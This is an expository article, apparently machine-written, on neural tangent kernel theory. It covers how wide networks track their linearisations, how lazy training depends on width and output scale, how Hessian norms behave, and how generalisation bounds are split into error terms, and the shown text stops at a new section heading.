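# How closely wide neural networks follow their linearised training dynamics, and what infinite-width assumptions cost in generalisation bounds

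## Wide networks, their linearisations and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to move the function's outputs on a set of example inputs towards known labels. The network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons, and its width is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, meaning each layer between input and output. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, and their training error is a non-convex function of the weights, so general theory gives few guarantees about where training ends or how the trained function performs on new inputs.

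When a network is wide enough and its output is suitably scaled, training moves each weight so little that the network stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. That expansion is linear in the weights, and gradient descent on a linear model with squared error has an exact solution. The solution is a kernel method, which predicts the output at a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. Kernel methods have a well-developed theory of test error, but how much of it carries over to an actual network depends on how close the network stays to its expansion and how much width that requires.

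### Networks and gradient descent

A two-layer network has one hidden layer and one output layer:

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ is a vector, $w_r$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $r$, $a_r$ is its output weight, and $\theta$ lists all the trainable weights. The activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) drew every $w_r$ from a standard Gaussian, set every $a_r$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and trained only the $w_r$. Most of the theory is easiest to see in this simplified model.

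A deeper network repeats the hidden layer. With $L$ hidden layers, all of width $m$,

$$h^{(0)}=x,\qquad h^{(l)}=\sqrt{\tfrac{c_\sigma}{m}}\;\sigma\!\left(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)}\right),\qquad f(x;\theta)=a\cdot h^{(L)}.$$

The constant $c_\sigma$, which equals 2 for the ReLU, keeps signals at roughly the same size from one layer to the next.

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ is the NTK scaling. At the start of training, the $m$ terms of the sum have random signs, so their total is of order $\sqrt m$, and dividing by $\sqrt m$ keeps the output of order 1 at any width. The factor also divides the gradient with respect to each hidden weight by $\sqrt m$, so a single weight in a wide network has little influence on training. Most practical code omits the factor and starts from smaller random weights instead. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*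 that the two versions train identically once the learning rates are rescaled by a width-dependent factor. Dividing by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ is called the mean-field scaling and leads to a different limit.

Given $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the square loss is $\ell(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i;\theta)-y_i)^2$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ takes $T$ steps of the form

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_k).$$

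Gradient flow, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\ell(\theta)$, is the limit of gradient descent as the step size $\eta$ goes to zero, with $k$ steps corresponding to time $t=\eta k$. Some papers average the loss over the $n$ examples instead of summing it. This divides all the rates below by $n$, which matters when comparing step sizes or training times across papers.

### The empirical tangent kernel

Gradient flow is a rule for weights, but the quantities of interest are outputs. The chain rule converts one into the other. Write $f_t$ for the network at time $t$ and $r_j(t)=f_t(x_j)-y_j$ for its error on example $j$; the vector $r(t)$ of these errors is the residual. The gradient of the loss is $\sum_j r_j\nabla f_t(x_j)$, where $\nabla$ means the gradient in the weights. So at any input $x$, whether or not it belongs to the training set,

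$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=\nabla f_t(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_t(x,x_j)\,r_j(t),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla f_t(x)\cdot\nabla f_t(x').$$

$K_t$ is the empirical tangent kernel. It measures how much a small weight change that moves the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. If $H_t$ is the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $K_t(x_i,x_j)$, the training errors $r$ satisfy $dr/dt=-H_t\,r$.

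This equation is exact at every width, but it is hard to analyse because $H_t$ depends on the weights, which change during training. In the two-layer ReLU model of Du and colleagues, $K_t(x,x')$ equals $x\cdot x'$ times the fraction of neurons that are active ($w_r\cdot x\ge 0$) on both inputs. The kernel therefore changes only when neurons switch on or off at one of the inputs.

### The linearised network and its exact solution

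The linearised network replaces $f$ by its first-order expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta)=f_0(x)+\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The linearised network is linear in $\theta$ but still nonlinear in $x$. In the two-layer ReLU model, the gradient at initialisation with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ for inputs that activate neuron $r$, and zero for other inputs. Training the linearised network therefore means fitting coefficients on fixed features, which are copies of the input gated by the random initial weights.

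Any smooth model stays close to its linearisation at the very beginning of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) gave the name lazy training to the less expected case where the two are still close when training stops, even though the loss has fallen a great deal, because the model's gradients with respect to its weights have hardly changed. The name can mislead, because although single neurons barely move in this regime, their many small changes add up to a finite change in the output. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the hidden layer as a whole does move. In their ReLU networks, trained on a text corpus, the last hidden layer ended at a distance of 4.9 from its starting values at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest change in any one neuron averaged about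 0.1. However, that largest change rose slightly with width, whereas infinite-width theory predicts that it shrinks, so the experiment is weak evidence about the limit itself.

Now train the linearised network by gradient flow from $\theta_0$. The chain-rule calculation goes through as before, except that the gradients are constants, so the kernel stays at its initial value $K_0$ and the matrix at $H_0$. The training errors then satisfy a linear equation with constant coefficients, $dr/dt=-H_0r$, whose solution is $r(t)=e^{-H_0t}r(0)$. Putting this back into the equation for a general input and integrating over time gives

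$$f_{\mathrm{lin},t}(x)=f_0(x)-k_0(x)^{\top}H_0^{-1}\left(I-e^{-H_0t}\right)r(0),$$

where $k_0(x)$ is the vector of similarities $K_0(x,x_i)$ and $H_0$ is assumed invertible. For gradient descent with finite steps, $(I-\eta H_0)^k$ takes the place of $e^{-H_0t}$, and the errors die out if $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H_0$. Nobody has to run the training: the kernel and the outputs at initialisation determine the whole trajectory.

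The matrix exponential becomes transparent in the eigenvectors of $H_0$. These are $n$ perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the space of training errors, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Along each direction the error decays independently of the others:

$$v_i\cdot r(t)=e^{-\lambda_i t}\;v_i\cdot r(0).$$

Training fits a pattern of labels faster when it lies along a direction with a larger eigenvalue. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, took this as an argument for stopping early, since the slower directions tend to be noisier. For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST and a network of width 10,000, they computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 (with an averaged loss). Errors along the leading direction, which is almost the constant function, would halve in about 15 units of time, compared with about 640 along the second direction and longer along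 the other 510.

### Two training points

With two examples everything fits on one line. Take the two-layer ReLU model with inputs of length one, and let the width go to infinity. The fraction of neurons active on both inputs then settles at a value that depends only on the angle between them, and Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write the resulting kernel as

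$$K^{\infty}(x,x')=\frac{(x\cdot x')\,\bigl(\pi-\arccos(x\cdot x')\bigr)}{2\pi}.$$

Suppose the inputs are 18 degrees apart. Their inner product is 0.951, and 45% of neurons are active on both, so

$$H^{\infty}=\begin{pmatrix}0.500&0.428\\0.428&0.500\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0.928, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0.072, so the average of the two predictions approaches its target about thirteen times as fast as their difference does. Let the labels be 1 and 0, and let both predictions start at zero.

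| Time | Average of predictions (target 0.5) | Difference (target 1) | Prediction at $x_1$ (label 1) | Prediction at $x_2$ (label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The second prediction starts out correct, gets worse until about time 3, and then slowly returns to the correct value. Because the inputs are similar under the kernel, raising the output at one raises it at the other, and training must undo this along the slow direction. Moving the inputs closer together slows this correction further, because for a small angle $\varphi$ in radians the lower eigenvalue is roughly $\varphi/2\pi$. With $n$ points, the smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$, written $\lambda_0$, plays the same role. Du and colleagues proved that $\lambda_0$ is positive whenever no two inputs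 are parallel.

A finite network gives slightly different numbers, because the 45% is replaced by the share of its own randomly drawn neurons that are active on both inputs. If the neurons are drawn independently, the slow rate at width 100 typically differs from 0.072 by about 0.015, or a fifth. At width 10,000, the typical difference is a tenth as large.

### The infinite-width kernel and where it came from

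In the two-layer model $K_0$ is an average over $m$ independent neurons, so the law of large numbers drives it to a fixed limit. For deeper networks the limit takes a layer-by-layer calculation. Start from $\Sigma^{(0)}(x,x')=\Theta^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'$. At each layer $l$, let $u$ and $v$ be Gaussian variables with mean zero and the covariances that $\Sigma^{(l-1)}$ assigns to $x$ and $x'$, and set

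$$\Sigma^{(l)}=c_\sigma\,\mathbb E[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)],\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(l)}=c_\sigma\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)],\qquad \Theta^{(l)}=\Theta^{(l-1)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(l)}+\Sigma^{(l)}.$$

The final $\Theta^{(L)}$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network whose layers are all trained. $\Sigma^{(L)}$ is the contribution of the output weights, and the product term is the contribution of the layers below. For given inputs, the kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, not on their random values. $K^\infty$ stands for this limiting kernel in general, and $H^\infty$ stands for its matrix on the training inputs.

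Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in June 2018. Since Radford Neal's work in the 1990s, researchers had known that an infinitely wide network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Jacot and colleagues extended the analysis to training. They showed that, for smooth activations and with the layers growing to infinity one after another, the tangent kernel converges to a deterministic limit and stays there for any finite training time. In October 2018 Du and colleagues showed that the squared training error of a finite two-layer ReLU network falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$ once $m$ is of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$. Their proof builds on an observation also made by Li and Liang, that most neurons keep their on-off pattern throughout training. In November *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima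 of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to deep networks. That December Chizat and colleagues argued that near-linear training was caused more by the scaling of the output than by the number of weights. In 2019 Lee and colleagues proved that the functions computed by a wide network and its linearisation converge to each other over the whole of training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof at finite width that a fully trained network predicts nearly what kernel regression with the NTK predicts.

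### Three functions and the two gaps between them

Discussions of "the NTK regime" often run together three different functions, all trained on the same data for the same time. The trained network $f_t$ has finite width, and its kernel $K_t$ is random and moves. The linearised network $f_{\mathrm{lin},t}$ has the same width and the same random draw of initial weights, but its kernel stays at $K_0$. The kernel predictor $g_t$ has no weights at all. It starts from zero and follows gradient descent with the deterministic kernel, so that

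$$g_t(x)=k^{\infty}(x)^{\top}(H^{\infty})^{-1}\left(I-e^{-H^{\infty}t}\right)y,$$

where $k^\infty(x)$ is the vector of similarities $K^\infty(x,x_i)$. As $t$ grows this becomes ordinary kernel regression without regularisation.

The linearisation gap, $f_t-f_{\mathrm{lin},t}$, exists because the kernel changes during training. The initialisation gap, $f_{\mathrm{lin},t}-g_t$, would exist even if the kernel never changed, because a finite network's initial kernel is random.

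The initialisation gap has a second component that width does not remove. With independent random weights, the initial output $f_0(x)$ is a random function of order one at any width. Training cancels it at the training inputs but only partly elsewhere, so two infinitely wide networks with different initial weights still disagree on new inputs. Theorists usually remove this term by design. A common method, symmetric initialisation, pairs every neuron in the last hidden layer with a copy that has the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight, which makes $f_0$ exactly zero. Arora and colleagues instead multiply the network's output by a small constant.

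Jacot and colleagues compared tangent kernels before and after 200 training steps. The kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits and found that the kernel's drift over training shrank roughly like $1/m$ as the width $m$ increased. The distance between a random initial kernel and its infinite-width limit shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$, so in this setting it is larger than the drift at large widths. This is consistent with their finding that a finite network's own initial kernel $K_0$ predicted its training curve better than the infinite-width kernel $K^\infty$ did.

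The random draw can reduce accuracy considerably. Arora and colleagues compared exact convolutional kernels with random ones computed from networks of 128 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width, on the task of telling aeroplanes from cars in the CIFAR-10 image collection. At depth 3, the random kernel classified 87.25% of images correctly and the exact kernel 92.15%. For a four-layer architecture that averages over image positions before its output, the random kernel scored 52.85%, barely better than guessing, and the exact kernel 94.50%. Although a network of 128 channels is narrow by the standards of this theory, we can clearly infer little about the linearisation of a particular finite network from a good result for the infinite-width kernel.

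### Risk, excess risk and the RKHS norm

The terms for performance on new data are standard, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, use them in the following form. The population risk of a predictor is half its expected squared error on a fresh example, $R(f)=\tfrac12\mathbb E[(y-f(x))^2]$. The best possible predictor is the regression function $f_\rho(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$, the average label at each input, and the error it leaves is noise in the labels. Excess risk is what a predictor adds to that minimum. Since the noise averages to zero at every input, the excess risk is half a mean squared distance:

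$$R(f)-R(f_\rho)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[(f(x)-f_\rho(x))^2\right].$$

Whether a kernel method can make the excess risk small depends on how well the target suits the kernel. Each kernel comes with a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), made of weighted sums of the functions $K(\cdot,z)$ and their limits. The RKHS norm is a measure of size on that space, and functions with a small norm are easy for the kernel to learn. Among all functions in the space that fit the training labels exactly, the fully trained kernel predictor has the smallest norm, and the square of that norm is

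$$y^{\top}(H^{\infty})^{-1}y=\sum_i\frac{(v_i\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

with $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ now the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $H^\infty$. Labels along slow directions are expensive. In the two-point example the labels $(1,1)$ give a squared norm of 2.2 and the labels $(1,-1)$ give 27.8, although the two label vectors have the same length. A function that separates two nearly identical inputs has to be large in the kernel's sense, and it also takes long to fit.

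The two gaps enter a test-error guarantee through the triangle inequality. With $\|\cdot\|$ for the root-mean-square size of a function over new inputs, and $T$ steps of training,

$$\|f_T-f_\rho\|\;\le\;\|f_T-f_{\mathrm{lin},T}\|+\|f_{\mathrm{lin},T}-g_T\|+\|g_T-f_\rho\|.$$

Current proofs still use this approach. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, use a version with four terms for deep ReLU networks. They evaluate the linear expansion at the trained network's final weights, which splits the linearisation gap into a term for the network's curvature between its initial and final weights and a term for the distance between the path those weights took and the path the linear model would have taken. The term $\|g_T-f_\rho\|$ concerns only kernel regression and does not involve width. The other two terms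 shrink as $m$ grows, provided the initial output is zero, but their bounds grow with the training time $\eta T$, so a longer run needs a wider network.

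## Why width and output scale make a network nearly linear in its weights

The linearisation gap comes from curvature. Suppose training carries the weights of a smooth network a Euclidean distance $s$ from where they started. Taylor's theorem, in the form that *Fit without fear* (2021) applies to wide networks, then gives

$$|f(x;\theta)-f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta)|\;\le\;\frac{s^2}{2}\,\sup\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|.$$

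Here $\nabla^2 f$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, and the supremum is taken over all weights within distance $s$ of $\theta_0$.

The weights cannot simply stay put, because the output has to get from $f_0(x)$ to the label $y$. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that this takes a distance of at least $|f_0(x)-y|/\sup\|\nabla f(x)\|$. If the weights travel about that far, and the gradient keeps roughly its initial size, the error of the linearisation as a fraction of the required change in output is at most about

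$$\frac12\,|f_0(x)-y|\,\frac{\sup\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f_0(x)\|^2}.$$

A network with a steep gradient reaches its labels before its curvature matters, even if the curvature is large in absolute terms.

### The criterion from one gradient step

Chizat and colleagues arrive at the same ratio by comparing two effects of a single gradient step. Write $h(\theta)$ for the vector of the model's predictions on the training set, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ for its first and second derivatives in the weights. The step $\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta_0)$ lowers the loss and also changes the derivative. To leading order in $\eta$, the relative changes are

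$$\frac{|\ell(\theta_1)-\ell(\theta_0)|}{\ell(\theta_0)}\approx\eta\,\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{\ell},\qquad \frac{\|Dh(\theta_1)-Dh(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|}\lesssim\eta\,\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|\,\|D^2h\|}{\|Dh\|}.$$

In lazy training the loss changes far more than the derivative does. Dividing one estimate by the other cancels $\eta$ and one factor of $\|\nabla\ell\|$, which leaves the condition $\|\nabla\ell\|/\ell\gg\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|$. For the square loss, $\ell=\tfrac12\|h-y\|^2$ and the gradient $Dh^{\top}(h-y)$ has size roughly $\|Dh\|\,\|h-y\|$. Substituting these and dropping a factor of 2 gives

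$$\kappa=\|h(\theta_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2}\ll1.$$

$\|Dh\|^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix, so the estimate of the gradient's size is accurate only when the residual lies along the leading eigenvector, and too large otherwise. In the two-point example of the previous section, a residual along the slow direction would produce a gradient 3.6 times smaller than a residual of the same length along the fast direction. The derivation also covers only one step, not a whole run. Chizat and colleagues note that the criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model with large $\kappa$ may still train lazily.

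### A sum of many neurons

To see what width does to $\kappa$, Chizat and colleagues write a two-layer network as

$$h(\theta)=\alpha(m)\sum_{r=1}^{m}\phi(\theta_r),$$

where $\theta_r$ holds the weights of neuron $r$, $\phi$ is a smooth function and $\alpha(m)$ is an output factor that may depend on the width. The neurons start independent and identically distributed, and their contributions average to zero.

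Each ingredient of $\kappa$ then has a definite size. The initial output is a sum of $m$ random terms that mostly cancel, so it is of order $\alpha\sqrt m$. The squared gradient norm $\|Dh\|^2$ adds up contributions from all the neurons and is of order $\alpha^2m$. The second derivative behaves differently, because no second derivative links the weights of two different neurons. The Hessian therefore consists of separate blocks, one per neuron, and its norm is that of the largest block, which is of order $\alpha$ however many neurons there are. Adding neurons makes the network steeper without making it more curved. Putting the sizes together,

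$$\kappa\;\lesssim\;\frac{(\alpha\sqrt m+\|y\|)\,\alpha}{\alpha^2m}\;\sim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

The $1/\sqrt m$ term comes from the random initial output, and the $1/(m\alpha(m))$ term comes from the labels. With the NTK scaling, $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$, both terms are $1/\sqrt m$, so training becomes lazy as the network widens. With the mean-field scaling, $\alpha=1/m$, the label term stays at order one at every width. Training eventually becomes lazy for any scaling asymptotically larger than $1/m$, meaning $m\alpha(m)\to\infty$.

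A small numerical example is a tanh network trained on the single input $x=1$ with label 1. Its hidden weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian, its output weights are fixed at $\pm1$, and the initialisation is symmetric so that the initial output is zero. Averaging over the Gaussian weights gives the following values.

| Output factor | Squared gradient norm | Hessian norm | $\kappa$ at $m=100$ | $\kappa$ at $m=10{,}000$ |
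|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt m$ | 0.46 | $0.77/\sqrt m$ | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| $m^{-3/4}$ | $0.46/\sqrt m$ | $0.77/m^{3/4}$ | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| $1/m$ | $0.46/m$ | $0.77/m$ | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Estimating how far each neuron has to move leads to the same conclusion. Under the NTK scaling, $m$ neurons can change the output by order one if each shifts its weights by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a helpful direction, since $m\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}=1$. The second-order effects depend on the squares of those shifts, so they add up to at most order $m\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\tfrac1m=1/\sqrt m$. Under the mean-field scaling, each neuron contributes only $1/m$ of its activation, so a typical neuron has to shift by order one. Shifts of that size are large enough for the curvature of the activation function to affect the output, even at infinite width.

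Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors by training two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width to reproduce a fixed ReLU network with three neurons and 100-dimensional inputs. With the factor $1/\sqrt m$ the networks generalised poorly as they grew wider, while with $1/m$ the test error stayed close to zero. This target favours the mean-field scaling, $1/m$, because a network can fit it better if its neurons can turn towards the target's three directions. The experiment still confirms that changing only the output factor can change what a wide network learns.

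### Scale without width

The definition of $\kappa$ applies to any differentiable model, not only to neural networks. If a model $h$ satisfies $h(\theta_0)=0$, multiplying its output by a constant $\alpha$ scales the second derivative by $\alpha$ and the squared first derivative by $\alpha^2$, while the residual remains $-y$. So $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$, and even a model with a handful of weights can train lazily when $\alpha$ is large.

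Chizat and colleagues proved this in their Theorem 2.2. The theorem assumes that $h(\theta_0)=0$, that the derivative of $h$ is locally Lipschitz (it changes at a bounded rate near any point), and that the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz. The loss need not be convex. Gradient flow trains $\alpha h$ on the loss divided by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the speed of fitting independent of $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large. Up to any fixed time $t$, the weights move by $O(1/\alpha)$ and stay within $O(1/\alpha^2)$ of the linearised model's weights, and the two models' outputs differ by $O(1/\alpha)$.

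The proof is short. Gradient flow never increases the loss, and the rescaled loss starts at order $1/\alpha^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the weights travel at most the square root of $t$ times that initial loss, which is of order $1/\alpha$. The tangent kernel of $h$ can therefore change only by order $1/\alpha$. The distance $\Delta$ between the outputs of the model and its linearisation obeys $\Delta'\le C_1/\alpha+C_2\Delta$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $\alpha$, and solving this gives

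$$\Delta(t)\le\frac{C_1}{C_2\,\alpha}\left(e^{C_2t}-1\right).$$

The exponential makes the bound uninformative for long runs, though a separate theorem for the square loss avoids it.

Liu and colleagues give an even simpler explanation of the effect for the square loss. Since $\tfrac{1}{2\alpha^2}\|\alpha h-y\|^2=\tfrac12\|h-y/\alpha\|^2$, training the enlarged model is the same as training the original one on labels shrunk by a factor of $\alpha$. A model whose output starts at zero needs to move very little to fit labels close to zero. If the initial output is not zero, it is enlarged too, and $\kappa$ levels off instead of vanishing. Experimenters who use output scale to control laziness therefore remove the initial output first. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) subtracts the untrained network's output from the trained network's, and also divides the loss by the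 squared scale.

The size of the initial weights can play the same role. A bias-free ReLU network with $q$ layers of weights is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^q$. Doubling the initial weights of a two-layer network therefore has the same effect on $\kappa$ as quadrupling its output. Chizat and colleagues tested this at a fixed width of 50, with 1,000 training examples in 100 dimensions and symmetric initialisation. As they increased the variance of the initial weights, the test loss rose and then levelled off at exactly the value the linearised network attains. Because the width was fixed, the transition must be due to scale.

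Output scale and width act together. Multiplying the output of a network with the NTK scaling by a further constant $\alpha$ changes the label term in the formula for $\kappa$ to $1/(\alpha\sqrt m)$. Experiments on deep networks agree. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) places the boundary between lazy training and feature learning at $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt m$. Once $\alpha\sqrt m$ reached about 1,000, the test error followed that of the frozen initial kernel. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the kernel's relative change is large when $\alpha\sqrt m$ is far below one and small when it is far above one.

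More recent work treats output scale as a setting to tune. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained standard image classifiers at fixed width until the networks fitted more than 99% of the CIFAR-100 training set. Shrinking the output by a factor of 16 raised the best test accuracy of one network from 53.57% to 59.76%. Shrinking it further lowered accuracy, so making training less lazy does not always help.

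### The Hessian of a deep network

Liu and colleagues attribute the near-linearity of wide networks to their structure rather than to scale. In the usual NTK setting, the initial output and the labels are both of order one. They argue that $\kappa$ is small there because the network's structure makes the ratio $\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|^2$ fall with width.

The two-layer formula partly supports both sides. The ratio $\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|^2$ changes when the output is rescaled, so on its own it cannot separate the effect of structure from that of scale. The term $1/\sqrt m$ measures curvature relative to the network's initial output. It does not contain the output factor, so only width reduces it. The term $1/(m\alpha(m))$ measures curvature relative to the labels and depends on width and scale jointly. A large enough scale therefore linearises almost any model that starts from zero output, but width linearises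 a network at ordinary output size only if its architecture keeps the curvature from growing with the gradient.

Liu and colleagues proved that common deep architectures do this. Fix any radius, and draw the initial weights of a network with NTK scaling and a linear output layer from a standard Gaussian. With high probability,

$$\|\nabla^2f(x)\|=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

at every point within that radius of the initial weights, where the tilde hides logarithms of $m$. The theorem requires smooth activations such as tanh, which excludes the ReLU. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with $m$ standing for the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, use the same bound in the form $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$, where $c$ depends only on the architecture.

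In a deep network the Hessian no longer splits into one block per neuron, so Liu and colleagues instead look at how sensitive the output is to each hidden neuron's activation. The largest sensitivity controls the Hessian, while the Euclidean norm of all the sensitivities controls the gradient. With one hidden layer every sensitivity is $\pm1/\sqrt m$, so the largest is $1/\sqrt m$ but the Euclidean norm is 1. The same gap holds in deeper networks up to logarithmic factors, because the output depends on the combined effect of many neurons that each contribute little. The remaining factors in the bound do not grow with width, though they can grow exponentially with the depth $L$.

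The absolute size of the Hessian is hard to interpret without comparing it to the gradient. If the code omits the factor $1/\sqrt m$ and starts from smaller weights instead, Liu and colleagues find a kernel of order $m$ and a Hessian of order $\sqrt m$. The Hessian then grows with width, but its ratio to the kernel is still $1/\sqrt m$.

### Wide networks that stay nonlinear

The requirement of a linear output layer is essential. Apply a curved function $\psi$ to the output of a wide network $f$, and the chain rule gives

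$$\nabla^2\psi(f)=\psi'(f)\,\nabla^2f+\psi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}.$$

In the Hessian of $\psi(f)$, the term with $\nabla^2f$ vanishes as the width grows, but the term with $\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}$ stays at order one because $\nabla f$ does. The tangent kernel of $\psi(f)$ at an input is $\psi'(f)^2$ times that of $f$, so it must change as $f$ moves from its initial value to the label.

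Liu and colleagues checked this with 60 one-dimensional data points in three classes and two-layer networks of 30 to a million neurons. They trained networks with a softmax, which turns raw outputs into class probabilities, and tracked the kernels of both the raw outputs and the probabilities during the same run. As width increased, the kernel of the raw outputs changed less and less, but the kernel of the probabilities changed substantially even at the largest widths. The raw outputs and the probabilities depend on the same weights throughout training, so small movements of individual weights cannot explain why a kernel stays constant.

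Part of the problem goes away if the softmax is counted as part of the loss, because the remaining network has a linear output layer. Plenk and colleagues proved that the raw outputs of such a network follow their linearisation under certain conditions on the training targets or with regularisation. Training can also succeed when the kernel changes. Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network with a nonlinear output reduces the square loss exponentially fast, provided the slope of $\psi$ stays away from zero.

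A narrow hidden layer between wide ones has a similar effect. Suppose the middle layer has a single neuron with value $z$. The layers before it form a wide network whose output is $z$, and training moves $z$ by an amount of order one. The layers after it compute a nonlinear function of $z$, so the whole network behaves like one with a nonlinear output. Liu and colleagues proved for one such network that the Hessian norm stays above a positive constant with high probability, however wide the other layers are. In experiments with outer layers of 10,000 neurons and a middle layer of 3 to 1,000, the relative change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

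Later work clarified when such a bottleneck prevents linearity. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) shows that a network can still become linear if a constant number of its neurons have few incoming connections. A narrow layer prevents this because it leaves every neuron in the next layer with few inputs. For networks with linear activations and one bottleneck, *A note on Linear Bottleneck Networks and their Transition to Multilinearity* (2022) shows that the second derivative stays at order one but the third shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. Each further bottleneck raises by one the order of the highest derivative that does not vanish.

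### The choice of norm

In lazy training under the NTK scaling, each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but the weight vector as a whole moves a Euclidean distance of order one at any width, as Liu and colleagues stress. The Taylor remainder therefore shrinks with width only because the Hessian does.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, ran into the issue while translating the theory into Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step checks mechanically. The setting is a two-layer network with smooth activation in which both layers train. One natural way to measure a change in its weights is the sup norm, the largest change in any one neuron. But a change of size one in the sup norm can move all $m$ neurons at once. Take the direction in which every output weight rises by one and every hidden weight vector moves one unit along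 $x$, starting from zero hidden weights and biases. Along it, the part of the output's second derivative that couples the two layers is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|=2\sqrt m\;\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|.$$

The Hessian is therefore of order $\sqrt m$ in the sup norm but $1/\sqrt m$ in the Euclidean norm. Zhu proved the Euclidean bound in Lean and did the sup-norm calculation on paper. An earlier lemma in the same Lean code assumed a Hessian bound of order $1/\sqrt m$ in the sup norm to obtain a linearisation error of the same order. The calculation shows that, near points where $\sigma'$ is not zero, this assumed bound cannot hold with a constant independent of width.

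Combining the sup-norm Hessian with a movement bound of order one gives a remainder of order $\sqrt m$, which is useless. Using the Euclidean norm with the same kind of movement bound gives $1/\sqrt m$. Zhu concludes only that the sup-norm proof fails, not that networks stop being nearly linear. Even that conclusion depends on the crude movement bound. For a fixed training set, Zhu's convergence theorem limits the movement of each neuron to order $1/\sqrt m$, so the sup-norm remainder is of order $\sqrt m \cdot (1/\sqrt m)^2 = 1/\sqrt m$. A proof can therefore use either norm if it bounds the movement tightly enough for that norm.

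## Bounding the gap over a whole training run

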